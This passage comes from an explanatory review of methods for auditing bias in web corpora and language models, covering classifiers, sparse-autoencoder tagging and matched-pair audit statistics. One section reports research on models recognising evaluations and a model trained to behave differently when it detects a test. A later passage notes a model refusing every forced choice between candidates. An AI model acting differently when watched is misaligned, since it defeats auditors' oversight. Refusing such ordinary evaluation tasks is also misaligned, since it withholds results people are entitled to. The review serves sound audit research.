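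Moderation models also disagree with one another. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three of them on sentences from Common Crawl. MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard's kappa with each of them was only 0.30 to 0.34. This is probably because the developers trained the models on different lists of harms, so an auditor who uses one also adopts its developer's view of what to flag. On sentences that simpler filters had passed, two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups.

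### Which groups the models miss

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Majumdar and colleagues calculated the false negative rate separately for each axis and subtracted the lowest from the highest. For Llama-3.1-8B given no examples, the difference was 60 percentage points, so the model caught most of the bias on one axis and missed most of it on another. Giving it ten examples halved the difference. The more consistent models, including DeBERTa-v2-XL and Qwen-2.5-72B, still had a difference of about 20 points.

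Nearly every model had the most trouble detecting bias against nationalities, and detection scores for bias about physical appearance were also low. The boundaries between categories may explain part of this. Under the researchers' rules, an insult to Mexicans counts as nationality bias but an insult to Hispanics counts as racial bias, and a model can easily confuse the two. Each score also covers a whole category, so a model might detect insults to one religion much better than insults to another without the religion score showing it.

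Models miss biased texts more often when the texts target two groups at once. On texts aimed at both gender and race, DeBERTa-v2-XL's false negative rate was 30 points higher than on texts aimed at the easier of the two alone. For gender and sexual orientation, the difference was 28 points. The differences were smaller for the prompted Llama-3.1-70B, at 9 and 16 points. Few of the biased texts target more than one axis, and fewer still target any particular pair, so the classifiers had few examples to learn from. A classifier that scores well on race and on gender separately may therefore be unreliable for auditing how a corpus portrays Black women, for example.

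### What it costs to read a billion texts

One billion texts at 13 milliseconds each take 13 million seconds, or about 150 days, if a program processes them one after another. At 591 milliseconds each, they take about 19 years. Processing many texts at once shortens the wait but not the total computing time.

| Model | Milliseconds per text | One stream | 1,000 streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 13 | 150 days | 3.6 hours |
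| DeBERTa-v2-XL | 102 | 3.2 years | 28 hours |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ten examples | 591 | 19 years | 6.8 days |

The comparison is rough because the researchers ran the classifiers on a single graphics card and reached the prompted models through an online service that used different hardware. All of these times are also too low for whole web pages, because most of the test texts are only a sentence or two long. A cleaned web document averages about 930 tokens, and the classifiers accept at most 512, so they would have to read a typical page in two pieces.

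A developer who can afford to train a large model can also afford to run a small classifier over the whole corpus, but an outside auditor with one graphics card would have to run it on a sample.

### Why most flagged texts would be harmless

Biased texts make up most of the test set but only a minority of a corpus, so a flagged text is less likely to be biased in the corpus than in the test set. If 1% of 10 million texts are biased, DeBERTa-v2-XL, with a false positive rate of 22.5% and a false negative rate of 4.7%, would correctly flag about 95,000 texts and wrongly flag about 2.2 million.

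| | Texts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 100,000 | 95,300 |
| Harmless | 9,900,000 | 2,227,500 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 2,322,800 |

Only 95,300 of the 2.3 million flagged texts are biased, or about 4%. On the test set, the same classifier with the same error rates is right about 92% of the texts it flags. In general, if p is the share of biased texts in the corpus,

share of flagged texts that are biased = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR]

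where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. If 10% of the corpus were biased, 32% of the flagged texts would be. For half of the flagged texts to be biased when p is 1%, the false positive rate would have to fall below 1%.

Passing the flagged texts to a larger model would help little with the prompted models in this study. Llama-3.1-70B wrongly flags 55.7% of harmless texts, so it would clear fewer than half of the false alarms. The biased share of flagged texts would rise from 4% to about 7%, even if the two models made unrelated mistakes.

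An auditor who knows the error rates can try to work backwards from the number of flags to the true share of biased texts:

p = (share flagged − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With 23.2% of texts flagged, the formula gives the correct answer of 1%. But the test measured the false positive rate only to within about 1.1 percentage points either way. If the true false positive rate were 21.4%, the formula would give 2.5%, and if it were 23.6%, the result would be negative. This uncertainty is too large for the classifier to measure something this rare, even with 10 million texts.

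The real figures may be less discouraging, because the harmless texts in the test set are unusually hard. Nearly all of them mention a group, and many were written to resemble a stereotype or reverse one. In one, a Mormon and an atheist discuss their love lives, and the atheist has several wives. The dataset labels this text unbiased because the familiar stereotype is about Mormons, although it could be read as biased against atheists. Most web pages are about topics such as recipes, football or software and should be much easier to identify as harmless.

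Results from Stranisci and colleagues support this. They ran their three moderation models, including the same version of Llama Guard, on 257,210 Common Crawl sentences that no simpler filter had flagged. None flagged more than 4.2%, whereas Llama Guard wrongly flagged more than 18% of harmless texts in the test by Majumdar and colleagues. The instructions differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. If DeBERTa-v2-XL's false positive rate on web text were 5%, the share of flagged texts that are biased would rise to only about one in six.

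People who check flagged web text reject most of the flags. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the moderation models flagged. One of the sentences praised a lesbian character and a Black drag queen in a story. These percentages probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the programs disagreed. The students also judged whether to remove each sentence, not whether it was biased. Still, an auditor should never report the number of flagged texts as the number of biased ones.

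### From labels to a comparison of groups

Whether a corpus treats one group worse than another matters more for an audit than how many biased texts it contains. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM pipeline that measures this in Common Crawl. A program first detects whether a text mentions a group, such as a religion or a nationality. A classifier then labels the regard the text shows for that group as positive, negative or neutral. Adding up the labels for each group lets an auditor compare the groups.

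Regard differs from sentiment, which is the overall mood of a text. "We were delighted when the Roma family finally moved out" has a cheerful mood but shows negative regard for Roma people. A program that counts positive and negative words would probably score it as positive.

Detecting the group first also reduces false alarms. Suppose that 10% of the 10 million texts mention a group and include all the biased ones. The classifier then runs on only 900,000 harmless texts instead of 9.9 million. At the same error rates, 32% of the flagged texts would be biased instead of 4%. But the pipeline misses hostile text that refers to a group only by a hint or a code word.

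A comparison of groups can also be valid even if the classifier is fairly inaccurate, provided it is equally inaccurate for each group. If 12% of the texts about group A and 8% of those about group B show negative regard, and the classifier misses 4.7% of the negative texts for both, it should still find a higher rate for group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of negative texts | 12% | 8% |
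| Share flagged if the false positive rate is 22.5% for both | 31.2% | 28.3% |
| Share flagged if the rate is 20% for A and 25% for B | 29.0% | 30.6% |

If the error rates are the same for both groups, the measured difference shrinks from 4 points to 2.9 but keeps its direction. If the false positive rate is 5 points higher for group B, auditors would misidentify which group is treated worse in the corpus. They therefore need to measure the error rates for each group separately, by having people check a sample of texts about each.

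Unequal error rates are a realistic worry. In sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged 30% of those mentioning women and 19% of those mentioning men. The figures were 38% for transgender people and 22% for cisgender people. Some of this may be accurate, since web pages may well contain more sexual or abusive text about women. The flag rates alone cannot separate a hostile corpus from an oversensitive model. (An auditor model may also judge the same words differently depending on who seems to have written them.)

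### Tagging each text with thousands of concepts

A classifier or a policy can find only the kinds of bias that someone thought to include. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for patterns without choosing them in advance. The method uses the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads.

1. A large "reader" model, here Llama 3.3 70B, processes a text. At each token, one of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers that represents what the model has taken from the text so far. These numbers are hard to interpret individually.
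2. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small network trained separately, converts this list into a much longer one of 65,536 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its training rewards it for two things, using few non-zero numbers and being able to rebuild the original list from them. As a result, each number tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs.
3. Another language model names the concepts. It compares ten phrases that activate a given number with ten that do not, and writes a short label for the difference.
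4. For each concept, a program takes the highest value anywhere in the text. If the value is high enough, the text gets that tag.

The tags cover style as well as subject, including slang, sarcasm and academic tone. The version that Jiang and colleagues used has 61,521 labelled concepts, which form about 1.9 billion pairs. To find the pairs that occur together unusually often, they scored them with a normalised form of pointwise mutual information:

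NPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / (−log₂ p(x, y))

Here p(x, y) is the share of texts that have both tags. A score of 1 means two concepts always appear together, and 0 means they appear together as often as expected by chance. The division lowers the scores of very rare pairs, which ordinary PMI tends to exaggerate.

Most pairs with a high NPMI are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet". To remove them, a program measures how similar the two labels in each pair are in meaning and keeps only the pairs with low similarity. In tests on real text, the cutoffs were an NPMI above 0.6 and a similarity below 0.2. A person then reads the remaining pairs and the texts they came from.

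To test the method, Jiang and colleagues took 990 texts from the Pile and added ten that a language model had written to contain an odd combination of traits. One set of ten was in Croatian and full of emojis, another explained the rules of baseball in slang, and a third put conservative economic opinions in academic prose. The autoencoder method recovered the planted combinations. A model that was given all the texts at once and prompted to list up to ten correlations found them only sometimes, and shuffling the texts could change its answer.

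In a larger test of 10,000 texts in ten batches, the prompted model was unreliable, but the autoencoder method again recovered all the patterns.

| Planted pattern | Batches where the prompted model found it, at 0.2% of texts | At 0.5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian with emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Baseball with slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Economics in an academic tone | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
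| Economics with conservative views | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The comparison somewhat favored the autoencoder method. The prompted model could give only ten answers per batch, while the autoencoder method produced a longer list of pairs. The researchers also knew which patterns they had planted and used keywords to pick out the relevant pairs. An auditor who does not know what to look for could overlook a relevant pair on the list.

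The method also found that in 5,000 comments from CivilComments, a collection of comments on news sites, tags for offensive language tended to occur with tags for race, gender and religion. A language model checked the comments and confirmed most of these links. The links do not show who was insulting whom, because a comment that condemns a racist insult could get the same two tags as one that makes it. An auditor would have to read the comments or run a regard classifier on them to find out.

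The tags can also show how two collections of text differ. A program calculates how often each concept occurs in each collection and subtracts one frequency from the other. Jiang and colleagues mostly used this method to compare the answers of different chatbots, but an auditor could use it to compare documents about women with documents about men. The method used 2 to 8 times fewer tokens than having a large model describe the differences directly. The reduction was largest when the researchers compared many models, because they could tag each set of answers once and reuse the tags. With only two sets, the method used about half as many tokens.

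The method still takes too much compute to run on a whole corpus, because every text has to go through a model with 70 billion parameters. The compute needed for a first pass is closer to what a prompted model uses than to what a small classifier uses. For now, the method suits samples of thousands of texts. An auditor can then train a small classifier to search the rest of the corpus for any suspicious pattern found in the sample.

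The autoencoder may also miss some of the bias an auditor is looking for, because Goodfire, the company that built it, removed many of the concepts it considered harmful before release. Some of the missing concepts may be slurs or hostile attitudes. The autoencoder may also lack concepts that are common on the web but rare in chats, because Goodfire trained it on conversations with chatbots. An auditor can test for such gaps by planting a few biased texts in a sample, as Jiang and colleagues did with their Croatian emojis, and checking whether the method finds them.

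## Testing the trained model with matched pairs

An audit of the corpus shows what a model could have learned about different groups, but not how the model treats them, partly because post-training changes how it responds. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI models before and after the last part of post-training, which rewards a model for good answers. The finished models' biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller, although both versions had learned from the same pre-training corpus.

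Auditors also test the model itself, usually with matched pairs. They send it two inputs that differ only in a cue to group membership, such as an applicant's name, and compare the outputs. Over many pairs, this shows whether the cue changes the output on average. The auditor only needs to send the model requests, so the method also works on commercial models whose training text and parameters are secret.

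### From job applications to prompts

The method comes from labour economics. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious applications for thousands of jobs, some under white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg, others under Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal. Eloundou and colleagues recount that applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Ordinary hiring records cannot isolate the effect of a name, because real applicants also differ in schooling and experience. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), the experiment became influential because it held qualifications constant.

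Researchers now run the same experiment on language models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 of them, each on 24,024 paired job postings. Models are easier to test than employers because they can assess the same résumé under forty names without one assessment affecting another. However, a model may detect that it is being tested, while the employers in the 2004 study had no reason to suspect an experiment.

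### Choosing a task and building the pairs

The task should resemble the model's intended use, because a bare prompt can hide a gap between groups. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to hiring prompts, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates for different groups then differed by up to 12 percentage points. Instructions to avoid bias had seemed to work in simple prompts, but they didn't work in these. Eloundou and colleagues came even closer to real use by replaying the first messages of stored ChatGPT conversations under different user names. They could not replay whole conversations, because a user's second message depends on the model's first answer.

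Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show how to construct a full set of inputs. For each of three tasks (hiring, lending and medical triage), they took 12 profiles with no demographic information. They put each profile under 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, which gave 480 applications per task. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four.

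Every profile is put under every name because differences between applications can otherwise look like differences between groups. In a side test of prompt wordings, the researchers used only some of the combinations of profile and name, and rewording the prompt seemed to shift the comparison between groups by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the Black and white names in that subset came with different applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the shift shrank to 0.01.

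An audit also needs control pairs, which differ in something unrelated to a group. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that résumé-retrieval models could react about as strongly to non-demographic edits as to demographic ones. Without controls, an auditor could mistake a generally unstable model for a biased one. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) includes two useful kinds of control. One replaces "Emily" with an invented name such as "Zephyrox", and the other swaps near-synonyms such as "dedicated" and "committed".

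### What else a name signals

Names are popular cues because they fit into almost any text without changing anything else. But they never signal race or gender alone, and can also suggest social class, religion or age. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) checked what models inferred from the names in its test and found that the social class a model inferred correlated with the race it inferred. If a model then scores a name lower, the auditor can't tell whether the model is responding to race, class or both.

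Name rarity also complicates these tests. Models read common names as a single token but often split rare ones into several. In the name list from *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, 16 of the 18 Black-associated names split into several tokens, compared with 8 of the 18 white-associated names. A model that handles rare names worse would therefore appear to have a racial bias. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) collected 300,000 choices between pairs of first names from six models. Gender had the largest effect on the choices, followed by age, name popularity and then race.

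Auditors can reduce these problems by matching names on popularity and period, and by using many names per group so that no single name's associations dominate. They should also try other cues, such as stating the group explicitly or mentioning membership of an organisation. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises a study of 14.8 million prompts in which Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects. Even the direction of the measured bias could depend on the cue.

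### Repeating the request

A chatbot chooses each token partly at random, so its answers to a matched pair can differ even if it isn't biased. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a user who asked ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The model gave both kinds of answer for both of the user names tested, but in different proportions. The difference disappeared when the researchers replaced "5" with "some".

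Auditors estimate such proportions by sending each prompt many times. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, collected 25 answers per prompt. Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Unsaid*, combined hundreds, because the model may produce a biased continuation only occasionally. Repetition makes the result for one pair more precise, but it doesn't show whether other pairs would give the same result. To estimate an average gap, adding new applications is usually more useful than repeating old ones.

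Repeated runs also show how much scores vary by chance, but the comparison must account for the number of groups. Morla and colleagues first compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two identical runs. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as substantial bias. They later proved that the ratio would be about 2.25 with no bias, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers tend to be further apart than two random numbers.

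### Working out whether a gap could be chance

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of each of 2,500 loan applications. The versions differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The counts below are illustrative but produce the same gap.

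| Decision | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Approved only with the minority religion | 224 |
| Approved only with the majority religion | 131 |
| Same decision for both | 2,145 |

The gap is (224 − 131) / 2,500, or 3.7 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain it, the researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs with the same decision. If religion made no difference, a flipped decision would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b flips one way and c the other, the test statistic is

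z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (224 − 131) / √355 ≈ 4.9.

Chance alone would produce a z beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time. It would produce one as large as 4.9 about once in a million times, so it is a very poor explanation for the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2.3 to 5.2 points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the auditor had sent 2,500 applications listing one religion and a different 2,500 listing the other, and the model had approved about half. The same gap would have given a z of only 2.6, because differences between the applications would have added noise.

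### How many pairs a small gap requires

Smaller gaps need far more pairs. If a share f of the decisions flip and the true gap is d, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is

n = [(z × √f + 0.84 × √(f − d²)) / d]²

where z is 1.96 for a single test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With f at 14%, as in the loan example, a 1-point gap takes about 11,000 pairs, or 22,000 requests.

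Most audits test several groups, tasks and cues, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests 100 hypotheses at the 5% level should expect five false alarms even if the model has no bias. The Bonferroni correction, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, divides the 5% among the tests. With 100 hypotheses, each has to pass at the 0.05% level, which raises the required z from 1.96 to 3.48.

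| True gap | Pairs needed for one hypothesis | Pairs needed for each of 100 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 440 | 1,000 |
| 3 points | 1,200 | 2,900 |
| 2 points | 2,700 | 6,500 |
| 1 point | 11,000 | 26,000 |

Testing in stages saved Arcuschin and colleagues about a third of their requests. They began with a small batch of applications, stopped early when the evidence was overwhelming, and dropped hypotheses that had almost no chance of succeeding. The significance threshold has to be much stricter in the early stages, because an auditor who keeps checking at the 5% level will eventually find an apparent bias by chance.

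Bonferroni limits the risk of making even one false claim. A less strict alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among those the auditor reports. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real gap. With 100 tests and a 5% limit, the first p-value must be at most 0.05% and the second at most 0.10%, rising to 1% for the twentieth and continuing at the same rate. The auditor finds the last p-value that meets its own threshold and reports that gap and every gap ranked before it. If that is the twentieth, about one of the 20 reported gaps may be false. That is acceptable for a list of leads to investigate, but Bonferroni is safer if a single false accusation would do serious harm.

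Vohra and Ravikiran applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to 36 planned comparisons, and none was statistically significant. To find out what their audit could have missed, they planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. Auditors who find no gap should always report the smallest one they could have detected, because a test with 50 pairs will find no bias in almost any model.

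### When many pairs share a few names

McNemar's test assumes that pairs are independent, which is wrong if the same few names appear throughout. Suppose an auditor produces 2,500 pairs from five names per group, and each name has its own small effect on the approval rate, with a standard deviation of 3 points, for reasons unrelated to the group. Even if the model treated both groups equally, the name effects alone would typically make their approval rates differ by 1.9 points, however many applications the auditor sent. Including that uncertainty lowers z for the 3.7-point gap from 4.9 to about 1.8, which is no longer convincing. With 50 names per group, z would be about 3.9.

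Vohra and Ravikiran handled this with a regression that gives each name and each profile its own adjustment. They also repeated the analysis leaving out one name at a time, to see whether any single name was responsible for the result. They still warn that five names per group and 12 profiles per task are few to generalise from.

### An audit with 1.9 billion data points

The largest matched audit so far, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), put the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries into sentences that a language model had written. It used four tasks for each kind of name, with about 1,000 sentences per task. Sixteen models classified the sentences in three languages with four styles of prompt, producing about 1.9 billion data points.

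The sentences contain all the evidence a model needs. In one, a country's funding claims collapse when its partners ask for proof, so the right label is "not credible" whichever country it is. The researchers read the probability of each label directly from the model, which avoids repeated sampling, and combined the probabilities into a score. They then calculated

bias = (score for this name − average for all names) / standard deviation across names

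and averaged the result over all the sentences.

Sentences written by a model could give misleading results, so the researchers also ran the test on news articles, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked statements. For two versions of Llama-3-70B, bias scores from the synthetic and natural texts correlated at 0.74 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that each version favours and disfavours the same names in both kinds of text. But GPT-5.1 wrote the synthetic sentences and rewrote some of the natural ones to remove revealing details, which may have made the two sets more alike.

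The models favoured left-wing over right-wing politicians and Western countries over the Global South, in every language and style of prompt. Larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones, with average magnitudes of 0.105 and 0.076. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced the magnitude from 0.432 to 0.346 but left the direction unchanged. (The paper gives the same two numbers for variation between languages, so one of these results may be a copying error.)

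With so many data points, almost any difference is statistically significant, so its size matters more. Model size had a modest effect, at 0.29 standard deviations, and instruction tuning had a very small one, at 0.09. The bias formula also divides by the spread across names, so a high average means that a name shifts the model's answers consistently, but not necessarily by much. The effect of model size may therefore only reflect larger models being more consistent.

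### How wording and format change the result

Many audits insert names into a few fixed sentences. Pelossi and colleagues cite evidence that such templates often elicit a model's grammatical patterns rather than its associations with a group. Bhetwal and colleagues found that name preferences depended heavily on the sentence. Averaging over many sentences helps. Elbouanani and colleagues found that the direction of the biases they measured stayed the same across prompt styles, although small changes in phrasing could shift the scores.

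The form of the question can matter even more. Marcuzzi and colleagues converted bias tests into two formats. In one, the model answered a yes-or-no question about a single person. In the other, it had to choose between two people from different groups, with no information to justify either choice. In one set of scenarios where being selected is an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B treated men and women almost identically when asked about them one at a time, but picked the woman nearly nine times in ten when it had to choose. Across 19 models, this forced-choice bias tended to grow with model size.

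Vohra and Ravikiran found no such jump, but they let the models rank candidates as equal. A forced choice between identical candidates measures how a model breaks ties, which matters only if the finished system must pick one person. The models also ranked the first-listed candidate 0.11 places higher on average, an effect comparable to or larger than any group difference in the rankings. Auditors can cancel out this effect by showing each group equally often in each position.

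### Models that recognise a test

Matched pairs could underestimate a bias if the model notices the test and behaves better than usual. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The probability that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors. Some of the transcripts came from two tests of group bias, KoBBQ and Discrim-Eval. The researchers asked the question outright, so their results are closer to an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

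A model that notices it is being tested may still behave as usual. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, so recognising a test can, in principle, change a model's behaviour. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are being tested.

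The evidence on group bias is also mixed. In an experiment on charitable aid, Lukk (2026) found gaps several times larger when the test was disguised. Vohra and Ravikiran set out to check that experiment with their own disguised test, in which the candidates in each ranking had different qualifications, balanced so that every group had equally strong candidates overall. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described the undisguised rankings as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time and the disguised ones 2% of the time. But the disguise did not reveal a hidden penalty. With extra data for hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty for Black candidates larger than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four, though they could not rule out penalties of the size Lukk had reported in lending and triage.

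The undisguised rankings were useless for detecting bias, because the models ranked the identical candidates as equal every time. The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties may not mean that they had detected a bias test. An auditor who wants an informative ranking therefore has to vary the qualifications, whether or not the model detects the test.

### Whether stereotype benchmarks predict behaviour in use

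Developers often report a stereotype benchmark instead of running a matched audit for each use. A well-known example is CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other contradicts it. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) explains that the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so a model with no preference would score 50%. Another benchmark, BBQ, gives the model a short scene and a question about two people that the scene doesn't contain enough information to answer. Its score is how often the model guesses in line with a stereotype. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but few people ask a chatbot to make such guesses about strangers.

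In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested whether such benchmarks predict bias in ordinary writing. They gave seven models three benchmark-style tests of gender and occupation, then had them write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. Choosing the least biased model by its benchmark result was no better than choosing at random. Results on one writing task also largely failed to predict results on the others, so a more realistic benchmark would not necessarily solve the problem. The study covered only seven models and one type of bias.

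Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. BBQ and a similar test, BiasAsker, had become nearly useless for comparing the models, which almost always gave a neutral answer. The other eight tests all detected gender bias but ranked the models differently. The agreement between their rankings was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance.

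The tests even found bias in different directions. Models choosing between equally qualified candidates favoured women, while models' descriptions of imaginary people followed traditional stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. Both results can be correct because choosing a candidate and inventing a character are different tasks, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

The tests may disagree partly because they are small, with only 12 to 40 questions each. Guey and colleagues estimate that ranking such similar models reliably would take about 40 questions for the hiring test, 250 for the invented people and 1,000 for a test of agreement with opposing statements. But when they added six weaker models, which should have been easier to tell apart, the tests still disagreed on the ranking. The study is also limited because they rebuilt all ten tests themselves and because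 nine models were too few to rule out weak agreement.

Refusals also complicate such rankings. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every forced choice between male and female candidates, so it had no score to rank on that test. Counting refusals as unbiased would give a model a good score for not answering, so Guey and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate separately.

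## Letting a model propose which biases to test

A matched-pair test finds only the biases someone thought to look for. An auditor who swaps the names on loan applications will not discover that the model also prefers applicants who write formally. Few people could list every trait that might matter, so some researchers use language models to propose traits to test.

Arcuschin and colleagues use a model to suggest which traits in an application might change a decision, so their method can find a group that nobody had considered. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI chose the groups themselves and used a model to look for differences between the replies each group received. Their method can reveal an unexpected kind of difference between familiar groups.

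### From 30 applications to a list of hypotheses

Arcuschin and colleagues studied yes-or-no decisions on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. For each task, their program follows six steps.

1. It sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and picks three from each.
2. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 applications and lists traits that might sway a biased human evaluator. For each trait, it writes one instruction for adding the trait to an application and one for removing it.
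3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows these instructions to turn each application into a matched pair.
4. GPT-5.2 grades up to 100 pairs per trait from 1 to 5 on whether anything else relevant has changed. The program drops the trait unless at least 75% of the pairs get a 4 or 5.
5. The target model decides on a batch of unedited applications. The program drops any trait that the model gives as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.
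6. The target model decides on the pairs, starting with 200 and doubling the number at each stage. Besides stopping early when the result is clear, the program drops a trait if the model cites it in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flips.

This leaves a list of traits that change decisions but seldom appear among the model's stated reasons.

The o3 model is not shown the target model's decisions, so it cannot choose traits because they happened to look important in the data. But the list still depends on which traits o3 comes up with. Its instructions draw attention to protected attributes, so it would probably have proposed gender and race whatever the applications contained. It may need an example to propose less familiar traits. If 1% of applicants mentioned a disability, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them only 26% of the time. An auditor can add hypotheses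 by hand, as Arcuschin and colleagues did in several follow-up tests.

Many hypotheses fail because the edits change too much. Grading by GPT-5.2 eliminated 235 of 556 traits, including nearly two-thirds of those for hiring. GPT-4.1-mini made résumés longer by adding duties and achievements, which could justify preferring the longer version. It made applicants seem older by giving them longer careers. None of the age pairs passed, so the target models were never tested for age bias.

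Some pairs that passed are odd. One edit changed "Neil" to "Neila", and another gave a Hindu affiliation to a man called Miguel Garcia. A target model could be reacting to the oddity instead of the trait. One of the researchers graded 75 pairs by hand, and the scores were within one point of GPT-5.2's on 80% of them, which is fairly loose agreement on a five-point scale.

### What seven models favoured

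After these checks, 321 traits remained across the three tasks. Tests on seven models found 52 significant effects that the models seldom or never cited. The gaps averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. Each number in the table is the gap in favour of the applicants named. Where the table gives a range, several versions of the same hypothesis produced a significant effect, for example one that changed a pronoun and one that changed a first name.

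| Model | Hiring | Lending | University admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Black 3.3 | Women 2.1; fluent English 3.5; formal tone 3.3 | Minority 4.9–5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Women 5.0 | Fluent English 4.8; formal tone 4.4 | Minority 4.7–5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Women 2.9 | Women 2.7–2.8; fluent English 2.1 | Women 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Women 2.8–3.0; Black 2.8–3.4 | Women 1.5–1.7 | Women 2.6–2.7; minority 2.6–2.9 |
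| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black 2.7–3.1 | Women 2.1 | None |
| QwQ-32B | Women 3.1–3.7; Black 3.5–5.1; Spanish speakers 4.0 | Women 2.2; minority 2.0–2.2 | Women 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Women 2.8–5.1; Black 3.0–3.7 | Minority 3.7–6.0; minority religion 3.7 | Minority 4.6 |

The 52 effects reduce to 31 separate entries because many are versions of the same hypothesis. GPT-4.1's six effects in hiring, for instance, come from three tests of gender and three of race.

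Every gender gap favoured women, and every gap by race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority. Such a consistent pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that post-training may overcorrect for older biases, but they have no direct evidence. The pattern may also depend on the job, since all the hiring decisions concerned one technical role. The models might not favour women for a job such as nursing.

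Only 35 of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, which seems to contradict the significance tests. This is probably because the formula for the intervals is meant for two unrelated samples, so it ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide. The paired test is more reliable here.

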